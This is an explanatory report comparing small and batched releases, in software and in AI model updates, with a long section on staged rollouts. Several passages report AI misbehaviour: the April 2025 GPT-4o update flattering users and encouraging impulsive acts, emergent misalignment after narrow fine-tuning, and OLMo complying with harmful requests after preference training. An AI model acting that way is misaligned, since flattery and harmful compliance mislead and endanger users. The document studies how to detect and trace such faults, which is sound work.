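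Savor and colleagues plotted monthly failures against monthly deployments. Each additional 1,000 deployments a month came with about 0.4 more critical failures, 1.3 more medium-priority failures and 6.1 more low-priority ones. The number of critical failures stayed almost constant while the engineering staff grew twentyfold and the code fiftyfold. This is good evidence that a company can release thousands of small updates without many serious failures.

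Facebook had no comparison group that bundled its changes, so its results don't show that larger releases would have done worse. Savor and colleagues also excluded every submission of more than 2,000 lines to avoid counting software copied from elsewhere, which removed the largest changes from the data. Quality slipped between early 2009 and mid-2010, when developers shipped more code and needed more urgent fixes. Facebook then slowed down somewhat to restore quality.

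OANDA, a currency-trading company with about 80 developers, released the same trading system in two ways, which allows a comparison that was not possible at Facebook. It deployed the system continuously for its own customers, but supplied it in bundles of thousands of changes to several large banks whose policies ruled out continuous updates. When one of the bank deployments failed, OANDA's developers found the cause much harder to isolate than in their own service. They had moved on to versions several generations newer and resented returning to obsolete code. Bugs that the banks considered minor stayed unfixed for months, even though they annoyed the banks' clients.

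This is the field evidence closest to the question of batched and incremental release, since the same developers shipped the same software both ways. It supports the view that bundles are harder to diagnose, and adds developers' forgetting as a cause.

But Savor and colleagues give no counts or hours for the comparison, and the two arrangements differed in more than release size. The banks ran the software on their own machines with their own modifications. They also tested each bundle far more extensively than OANDA tested a single change, so a bundle may have reached users with fewer faults, even though each fault was harder to trace.

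OANDA also had a serious failure despite releasing small updates. One deployment cost the company a significant amount of money within seconds. Its automated tests had caught the bug, but developers had stopped paying attention to them after too many false alarms.

Facebook's mobile apps provide the best before-and-after evidence, because the company shortened their release cycle at known dates. Developers kept adding changes at the same pace, but Facebook released them every four weeks, then every two, and for Android every week. *Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook* (Rossi, Shibley and colleagues, 2016) found no abrupt change at those dates in the crash rate, the problems serious enough to hold up a release, or the number of late repairs. It measured the last two per day of the release cycle, which avoids DORA's counting problem.

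This result would be expected if faults depend on how many changes developers make, not on how they group them. But during the same period, Facebook also added many testing tools, in 2015 and 2016, and its release team believed it had become stricter about which problems should delay a release. These changes could have hidden a small effect of the shorter release cycle.

Rossi and colleagues also found that developers submitted more changes on the last day before a release closed, and that releases with a larger share of last-day changes needed more repairs. The likely reason is that developers rushed to meet the deadline. If so, bundling changes into longer cycles would add faults by giving developers more reason to hurry unfinished work in. A developer who misses a monthly release waits four weeks for the next one, compared with seven days for a weekly release.

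### The size of a single change

A release can be large because it contains many changes or because one of its changes is large. Research on the size of individual changes goes back further. Purushothaman and Perry (2005), in *Toward Understanding the Rhetoric of Small Source Code Changes*, studied the history of a telephone-switching system and estimated that a one-line change had less than a 4% chance of introducing a fault.

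A 4% fault rate for one-line changes doesn't settle whether to split large changes. At that rate, fifty one-line changes would introduce two faults on average, so splitting a fifty-line change into single lines would reduce the total only if the original introduced more than two. A larger change can carry more risk than a smaller one but less risk per line, so a comparison has to hold the total amount of work constant.

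In the Firefox study, Khomh and colleagues made a rough comparison of how well code size, complexity, the number of files per change, development time and release cycle length explained differences between versions. The first three explained little. Of the differences the model could explain, cycle length accounted for most of those in daily crashes, and development time for most of those in bugs. But much else changed at Mozilla when the cycle length changed in 2011, so the cycle length result may reflect other things that happened that year.

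Easier review is a stronger reason to split work. According to DORA's page on small batches, large changes are difficult to review, test and integrate safely, and AI tools tend to produce them. A reviewer can read thirty lines more closely than three thousand. Because review happens before release, a team can review small changes separately and still ship them together.

### The TSB migration

The surveys and company studies mostly concern routine updates, but the British bank TSB's 2018 migration is a documented case of a very large step. After separating from its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group, TSB kept running on Lloyds' systems. Over a weekend in April 2018, it moved its customers to a new platform built by a technology subsidiary of its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell.

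The customer data transferred successfully, but the platform immediately began to fail, disrupting branch, telephone, online and mobile banking. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. They found that the problems had affected all of its branches and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers, and that the bank took until December 2018 to return to normal. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress.

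Slaughter and May, the law firm that reviewed the migration for TSB's board, concluded in 2019 that the platform was not ready for the full customer base and that its operator was not ready to run it. The firm criticised the board for not looking closely enough at the decision to migrate mostly in a single step. Testing was also incomplete, because the operator had tested only one of the platform's two data centres under heavy load.

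TSB shows how much damage one large step can do, but the bank both introduced an entire new platform and moved nearly all its customers to it at once. Moving them in groups would have limited how many people were exposed without making the technical change any smaller. Much of the harm is therefore evidence against moving nearly everyone at once, not against the size of the technical change, since a platform of this kind may be impossible to introduce piece by piece. Better load testing might also have prevented some of the failures without any change to the schedule. People study TSB because it failed, and without a count of similar migrations that went well, we can't use it to estimate how likely such a failure is.

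### How strong the software record is

No study here assigned release sizes at random, so factors other than release size could explain the results. The best-supported conclusion is that organisations with good automation can release small changes very often without an increase in serious faults. Facebook did so on its website for six years, and in its apps as it shortened their release cycle several times.

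There is moderate evidence that small releases make faults quicker to trace and repair. OANDA's experience, Firefox's fixing times and DORA's recovery times all support this, and they have different weaknesses. However, Firefox's fixes did not reach users any sooner with smaller releases.

The evidence that small releases contain fewer faults for the same amount of work is weak. The DORA failure rates most often cited for this claim could result solely from how failures are counted, and the two before-and-after studies found no clear drop in faults. Rushing to meet deadlines is a plausible reason to expect some effect, but nobody has measured the size of that effect across whole releases. The case for small releases in software therefore rests mainly on developers' ability to find and withdraw the change responsible after a fault appears.

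## Tracing a failure to its cause in an AI model

Developers can't remove one part of an update to a trained language model and leave the rest alone, as they could with a faulty line of code in ordinary software. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, and each training step can change a very large number of them slightly. The same weights produce the model's code, its medical advice and its refusals, so training meant to improve one of these can change the others.

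Removing one part of an update usually means retraining. Suppose a company starts with weights w, trains on dataset A, which changes the weights by a, and then trains on dataset B, which changes them by b. The final weights are w + a + b. If A turns out to be harmful, the company can't simply subtract a, because b came from training that started at w + a. Training on B from w would have produced a different change. To see what the model would have been like without A, the company has to go back to w and train on B again. If it mixed A and B in one run, there is no separate a to subtract.

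The parts around the model are easier to deal with because they are ordinary text and software. They include the system prompt (standing instructions the company places before each conversation), filters that block certain requests or answers, tools the model can use, and the serving code that runs it on the company's machines. A company can revert one and keep the others, and it can search them for the cause of a failure by bisection, as in any program.

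### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers built such updates by testing many small adjustments to training separately, then combining them into one model and evaluating that model before launch.

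This update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals and gives each signal a weight. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

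Two changes can together cause a failure that neither would cause alone. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer three points higher. With weights of 0.80 and 0.20, the honest answer leads by 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Two changes then each move 0.04 of weight from the main signal to user feedback. After either change alone, the honest answer still leads, by 0.76 − 0.72 = 0.04. After both, the flattering answer leads by 0.84 − 0.72 = 0.12, so training starts to favour flattery.

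OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. The company launched the model because of the trial users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update reached all users between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which quickly removed much of the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI could only replace the weights as a whole, users presumably lost the update's other improvements too.

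The case is weaker evidence against bundling than it first appears, because OpenAI's assessment was early and included no results from runs that left out one change at a time. The user-feedback signal might have caused most of the flattery on its own. The earlier tests of single changes don't rule this out, because they didn't measure sycophancy. If OpenAI had released the changes one by one, the flattery would probably have become noticeable soon after one of them, leaving fewer possible causes to check. But it might also have grown in smaller increments, and users might have taken longer to notice it.

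### A habit that grew over several releases

A more trivial fault at OpenAI did grow gradually. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, but this didn't seem alarming. A larger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation, which found the word concentrated among users who had chosen an optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so on average they used the word about 78 times as often as other responses did.

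Investigators then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. OpenAI had applied this signal only in training with the Nerdy prompt. But as the words became more common in answers with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. Some of the model's answers went into later training data, which reinforced its use of the words.

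OpenAI traced this fault and reported no retraining to isolate it. It could do this because the words were easy to count, the habit was concentrated in one labelled part of the product, and the company could check how each reward signal scored the answers. A fault such as subtle flattery would offer fewer clues.

The tracing was also slow. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training data contained many of the creature words. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but for GPT-5.5 it also had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the goblins. The company noticed the sycophancy within three days, while the goblins lasted for months over several releases. The goblins were less urgent, which explains some of the gap. Even so, frequent releases do little to help developers spot a fault that grows slightly with each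 one.

### Overlapping faults outside the weights

Faults in the parts around a model can also be hard to trace if several overlap. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation:

- A routing error connected with the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) affected requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them.
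- A wrong server setting corrupted answers from Opus 4 and 4.1 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, which Anthropic said created "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". The search methods developers use in ordinary software work best when a failure has only one cause, and this failure had three. On 9 September, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults as resolved, while the company's full explanation later that month described three.

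According to the log, the first problem with Sonnet 4 began on 5 August, about three weeks before the others appeared. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to passages quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. Detailed user reports helped the company isolate the faults.

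Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

| Change | In use | What users noticed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers | Return to a higher default |
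| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that repeated it every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | A fix to the code |
| A prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Removal of the instruction |

The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to see, and confirming its cause took more than a week.

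The prompt instruction went out on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so people who switched to it got both changes at once. Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to find the effect of each one and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and the new weights couldn't have caused the drop on the older model. Anthropic reverted the instruction four days after releasing it. The instruction had done damage in combination with other prompt changes. OpenAI suspected that its GPT-4o changes had also done damage in combination, but Anthropic could test its own prompt changes without retraining a model.

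In both of Anthropic's cases, at least one fault was still unresolved when another began. In Claude Code, the first two faults overlapped for nearly two weeks, and the third began only after the company had fixed both. Software teams that release small changes also face overlapping faults when they are slow to notice one. But once Anthropic understood each cause, it could correct only the part responsible.

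### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have produced much more serious examples of training that spreads beyond its target. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished language models, meaning they trained them further, on a small dataset of insecure computer code. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) recounts that the models became broadly misaligned on prompts unrelated to code. In a related experiment, training on outdated names for birds led to behaviour typical of the nineteenth century in other areas. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour produced by narrow training.

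*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such failures can arise even when the fine-tuning data make up only a small fraction of the training corpus. A release with few changes or little new training can therefore still alter a model's behaviour substantially.

Later studies have reproduced the effect, but researchers disagree about how stable it is. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that it has been found in many model families and datasets, but that the measured rates depend on a small set of test questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds. Some tests also fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. The team measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, in eight models and with 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways.

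*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It also induced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but the results were very sensitive to minor features of the data. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an effect of response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This makes emergent misalignment a less certain danger in any given update, but it also makes failures harder to trace to a cause, since a detail as incidental as response length can change the outcome.

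How far unwanted behaviour spreads is somewhat predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often models showed a learned behaviour in the subject they were trained on with how often they showed it in other subjects. After a probit transformation, which converts each percentage to a position on a bell curve, the points for each pair of subjects fell near a straight line. The line was largely the same across model families, sizes and training settings, as long as training updated every layer of the network. Developers therefore generally couldn't adjust those settings to limit the spread without also limiting what they wanted the model to learn.

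The starting model matters too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Behavioral Couplings* shows that training on documents can link two behaviours with no visible effect until later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. If a developer then withdrew only the latest change, the symptom would stop but the older cause would remain. Small releases help less here because the developer also has to check changes from earlier releases.

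Most of these experiments used data that researchers chose to provoke a reaction, so they don't measure how often a commercial update goes wrong. The sycophancy and goblin cases suggest that milder versions of these reactions occur in commercial training.

### Answers that get worse in a better model

Ordinary updates also cause failures without any misalignment. A negative flip is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the term for model upgrades in general. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured these flips in successive open models of seven to nine billion parameters. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, accuracy on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 points, or about 63 questions. But the new model missed 365 (29.3%)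 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly, so it must have correctly answered about 428 that the old one had missed.

The table gives Sheng and Lu's results for MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. "Lost" is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong.

| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in score (points) | MMLU-Pro: lost | GSM8K: change in score (points) | GSM8K: lost |
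|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

Some of the lost multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses, since the old model tended to have little confidence in them. The link between low confidence and lost answers was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming, where updates lost 10% to 14% of the correct answers on one of the two tests.

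Smaller capability jumps don't seem to protect users from these losses. *MUSCLE* (2024) reported negative flips of more than 60% in some updates, and more of them where the gain in performance was smaller. The MMLU-Pro figures show the same pattern only slightly, and the GSM8K figures don't show it. Part of the relationship is arithmetical, because a new model that gets nearly everything right has few wrong answers left to count as losses. Still, several small updates could each disturb people who rely on particular answers, while one large update would disturb them only once, which is a point in favour of batching.

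Predicting which answers an update will break is difficult. Sheng and Lu tested measures such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' outputs, and none worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three cases they examined, by 1.8 points. In the other two, the old model's mistakes roughly cancelled out the answers it corrected.

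### Retraining without one ingredient

The most direct way to find a cause in the weights is an ablation run, in which developers train the model again without one ingredient and compare the results. An update with ten ingredients needs ten runs to leave out each one, 45 to leave out each pair, and 2^10 = 1,024 to cover every combination. Bisection would need only a few runs if a single ingredient caused the failure, but each would still require training the model again. Training results also vary by chance, so developers may have to repeat a run before they can trust a small difference.

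Some formal methods give each ingredient a fair share of the credit or blame by averaging its effect over many combinations of ingredients. They usually require repeated retraining, which *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes as infeasible even for moderately sized models.

Short fine-tuning runs take much less compute. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) timed fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, on models of 12 and 14 billion parameters. The runs took about half an hour to two hours on one graphics processor. At that speed, a developer could easily test ten ingredients of a small update. Testing is harder for pretraining and long reinforcement learning runs, and for faults that depend on both.

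*From Data to Behavior* also presents a way to forecast unwanted effects before any training, which took between about a quarter and a tenth of the computing time of the LoRA runs. In one test, the method predicted a rate of 23.2% for an unwanted behaviour, but the rate after training was 63.4%. A developer can use such a forecast to decide which data to examine more closely, but this one was far too low to show how serious the effect would be.

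### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Model diffing means finding differences between two models without deciding in advance what to look for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to version control, which lets programmers see what changed without rereading all the code. Some methods compare features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable topic or behaviour. A crosscoder learns one set of features for both models and identifies those that appear in only one model. Earlier work of this kind helped reveal the internal mechanisms behind emergent misalignment.

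Other methods compare only the models' answers, so outsiders can use them on commercial models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 real user prompts to pairs of models and had another language model describe the differences. They found several undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with formatted equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

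Kempf and colleagues also tried the method on models with known alterations. In a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, it detected the harmful advice, although the model gave such advice on only 3.4% of the test prompts. In a second model, trained to assume that the user was a woman, it missed the assumption, which the answers never stated explicitly. It instead found side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. A developer who relied on the method would have noticed that the model had changed but missed the assumption about the user's gender.

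Methods that examine a model's internals might have revealed the hidden assumption. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the features these methods extract may not accurately represent what is happening in the model, and that it is hard to tell which features came from the fine-tuning. Comparing two models is even harder when their designs differ, as often happens between generations, though *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* demonstrates that it is possible.

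A diff between two models shows how they differ, but not which dataset or reward signal caused the difference. It is most useful when developers made few changes between the models, because they can then match a difference to a plausible cause and test that cause with an ablation run.

### Tracing behaviour to the training data

Another group of methods tries to identify the training examples behind a behaviour. The classic approach uses influence functions, which estimate how the model would change if developers removed one example, without retraining it. Let θ be the trained weights, f a measure of the behaviour, and ℓ(z) the model's error on example z. For n training examples, removing z changes f by approximately

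(1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The two gradients (∇) measure how sensitive the behaviour and the error are to each weight, and the matrix H describes how the average training error curves around θ. For a model with seven billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to use approximations. The formula also relies on the removal changing the weights only slightly.

The estimates can poorly predict what happens when developers act on them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting data in language models. Checking them also takes a lot of compute, because an exact answer requires retraining, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out.

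The most discouraging result comes from *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post about experiments on OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The researchers tried many of the standard filtering methods, and none beat random filtering on most behaviours. For instance, they tried to stop a model from telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling", but removing the 10% of documents that the methods selected did not make the model say this less often. The same methods did work when the researchers mixed data that causes emergent misalignment into harmless data.

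A likely reason is that many parts of the data produce the same behaviour. The post reports that training on a narrow subset, such as coding problems alone, could reproduce most of the general habits of an AI assistant. If several parts of the data are each enough to produce a behaviour, the behaviour remains when any one of them is removed, so none is a cause in the strict sense that Cleve and Zeller used for software.

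Tracing works better when a behaviour has a more concentrated source. During preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to trace this change to particular training examples. Filtering out those examples and retraining significantly reduced the harmful behaviour. *Concept Influence* reports that probes performed about as well as a fuller method and ran more than ten times faster.

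Developers can use similar methods before training. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, used preference data alone to predict how training would change a model's values. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Safety-related values rose in an earlier stage of training, then fell during preference training. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* found a similar trade-off in two public preference datasets. Both improved general performance, so a developer who looked only at the average score would have accepted them, but they made models less robust to certain harmful requests.

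Much of the work on tracing failures depends on models whose makers publish the whole training process. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, argues that this openness lets researchers isolate the effect of each training choice by experiment instead of guessing. A company has the same access to its own models, but outsiders who find a fault in a commercial model usually lack it.

### What small steps still provide

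A small update gives developers fewer possible causes to investigate, even when they can't remove changes from a model one at a time. Testing the model without each change, and without each pair of changes, would take six more training runs for an update with three changes and 55 for an update with ten. The previous version is also recent and similar, so a comparison of the two is easier to interpret and a rollback disrupts users less.

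A company can get part of this benefit without releasing each version separately. It can train in short stages, save the model after each one, and release the results together, much as a software team records changes separately but ships them together. If something fails, it can compare the saved versions. It has to plan this in advance, because a single long run on a mixture of data and rewards leaves no versions that differ by only one dataset or reward.

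Saved versions are less useful if the company doesn't know what to test for. OpenAI had tested the changes in its GPT-4o update separately, but the sycophancy became clear to the company only after the public began using the combined model. When a fault is discovered this way, releasing the model after each stage lets the company link the first complaints to a few recent changes, if the fault is large enough for users to notice.

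## Releasing to a few users first

If some faults only show up in real use, a staged rollout, which starts with a small share of users, can at least limit how many people run into them. Engineers call the first stage a canary release, after the canaries that miners took underground because dangerous gas affected the birds sooner than people.

### How a staged rollout works

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large online services, describes the method:

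1. Engineers send a small share of traffic, say 5%, to the new version. The rest stays on the old version and serves as a control group.
2. They compare the two groups over the same period, using measures such as the share of failed requests and the response time.
3. If the new version is clearly worse, they return its traffic to the old one. If the two look alike, they give the new version a larger share and compare again, until everyone has it.

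The old and new versions have to run at the same time. If engineers compared the new version this week with the old one last week, they could mistake an ordinary change in traffic for an effect of the release.

Google gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it is released to 5% of traffic instead of everyone, it fails only 1% of all requests. That is barely visible in the overall figures, so engineers have to track each version separately.

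*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated the comparison. The system checked hundreds of thousands of changes a day and could return a pass or a fail from as little as five minutes of data. It tested only whether the new version was meaningfully worse than the old one, not whether either was healthy, so a slow decline over many releases could pass every check.

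There is little evidence on how many incidents staged releases prevent. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, but this figure is self-reported and appears in Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, a page promoting a tool for canary releases.

### What a small group can reveal

The size of the first group limits which faults it can reveal. Suppose a failure happens independently with probability p in each conversation. The chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. So if a company sees no failures in n conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

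By the same rule, a harm that occurs once in a million conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about three million conversations. The table applies this rule to an imaginary service that handles 100 million conversations a day.

| Harm occurs once in | Conversations needed | Time with 1% of users | Time with all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |
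| 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1 million | 3 million | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 100 million | 300 million | 300 days | 3 days |

These times are correct only if the company recognises the harm whenever it occurs. If its monitoring catches only one case in ten, every figure in the last three columns is ten times larger.

The table also shows that staging limits harm during the time the company needs to notice a problem, understand it and withdraw the release. If that takes a day, a one-in-a-million harm happens about once at the 1% stage and about 100 times in a full release. If the company spotted every harmful conversation immediately, about the same number would occur before the first discovery with or without staging, though a full release would reach that point sooner.

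Many faults make an existing kind of failure more common rather than introducing a new one, and these are harder to detect. Suppose users complain about 1% of conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about 1,000 conversations with the new version. Detecting a rise to 1.1% takes about 80,000. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* therefore recommends using a 1% stage to look for obvious harm, such as a fivefold increase in crashes, rather than subtle effects.

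Bundling changes can help engineers notice harm sooner. If ten changes each raise the complaint rate by 0.1 percentage points, the combined rise shows up within about 1,000 conversations, while the rise from one change released alone takes about 80,000 to detect. However, with the bundle, engineers will have ten possible causes to investigate.

### Changes that reached everyone at once

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million Windows computers, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of its main program already went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike also sent out small data files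 that helped the program recognise new threats, and these skipped the stages so that the company could respond quickly to attackers.

The update of 19 July added two items to one of these files. One of them made the program look up a 21st input when it had only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the mismatch to a version of the program released in February. It had gone unnoticed because neither CrowdStrike's tests nor its four earlier items used the 21st input. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the number of machines online took about ten days to return to roughly 99% of its earlier level. CrowdStrike concluded that it should release these items in stages too, and wait before each wider release.

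Google rolled out the code behind its outage of 12 June 2025 region by region, but the rollout did not reveal the fault. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page kept by Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report. On 29 May, Google began adding a feature to the software that checks whether each request is within a customer's limits. Nothing used the new code until 12 June, when someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the software crashed in every region.

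Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty feature within 40, although one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google believes it would have caught the problem if it had also turned the feature on gradually. Releasing to a small group first reveals faults only in what that group uses, so it can miss faults in a new AI ability that few early users try.

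Cloudflare estimates that roughly 20% of websites use its services (Krebs on Security, 2025). It had two such outages within three weeks. In the first, on 18 November 2025, a database change doubled the size of a file that helps the company detect automated visitors. The file exceeded a limit in the software that routed traffic, and the software failed. Cloudflare (2025) explained that it refreshed this file across its whole network every few minutes because attackers change tactics quickly. Most traffic recovered after about three hours.

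In this case a gradual rollout made the diagnosis harder. Cloudflare was updating the database in stages, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database produced it. The network kept recovering and failing, and engineers first suspected an attack. A partial rollout helps with diagnosis only if engineers know which results came from the new version.

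On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually releasing protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability when its staff found that an internal testing tool could not handle the change. They turned the tool off with a kill switch, a safety feature for disabling faulty rules, and this second change reached every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), it triggered a bug that had gone undetected for years, and sites accounting for about 28% of the company's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) strongly supports kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can cause new kinds of failure.

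Cloudflare already released software in stages, starting with its own employees and then customers on the free plan, but it did not stage changes to settings. *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to stage those too, and in 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. Most internal changes to settings now go out progressively and roll back automatically if something fails, and software that receives an unreadable file keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare also deployed one of its systems more than 50 times in a week, in waves that often overlapped. This shows that even very frequent releases can be staged, although Google advises running only one canary release at a time because overlapping ones can make the results harder to interpret.

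All three companies staged their main software but let some data or settings reach everyone at once. An AI company could easily leave the same gap by releasing each new model in stages but changing the system prompt for all its users at once. As with the TSB migration, though, we can't infer how often staging works from a few well-known failures.

### Knight Capital's incomplete rollout

Staging can also cause harm by leaving old and new versions running side by side. Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute malfunction on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the incident in detail.

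To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight began installing new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had previously switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the programme opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order had been filled, and turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders on the market.

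Knight's staff made things worse by rolling back. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then also began to run Power Peg. Returning to an old version is safe only if that version still works under current conditions.

Knight installed the software in stages, but customers could not place the new kind of order until 1 August, so all eight servers received their first ones that morning. Knight therefore had nothing to compare between stages, and took on the risk of mixed versions without the early warning that staging is meant to provide. Before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them.

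### Exposure and batch size

The expected number of people a fault harms is roughly N × s × r × t, where N is the number of users, s the share who have the new version, r the daily chance that the fault harms each of them, and t the number of days before the company stops it. Releasing to a few users first reduces s, whatever the batch size. Batch size mainly affects r, because a release with more changes is more likely to contain a fault.

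A company can therefore release a very large batch in stages or send a tiny one to everybody at once. CrowdStrike's batch was very small, with only two items. If the company had sent it to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 80,000 computers would have crashed instead of eight million.

Staging also weakens the best-supported argument for small releases, which is that they make a faulty change easier to find and withdraw. Engineers can withdraw a bad release from the first group of users without knowing which change caused the problem. They still have to find the cause before releasing the good changes, but most users are unaffected while they look.

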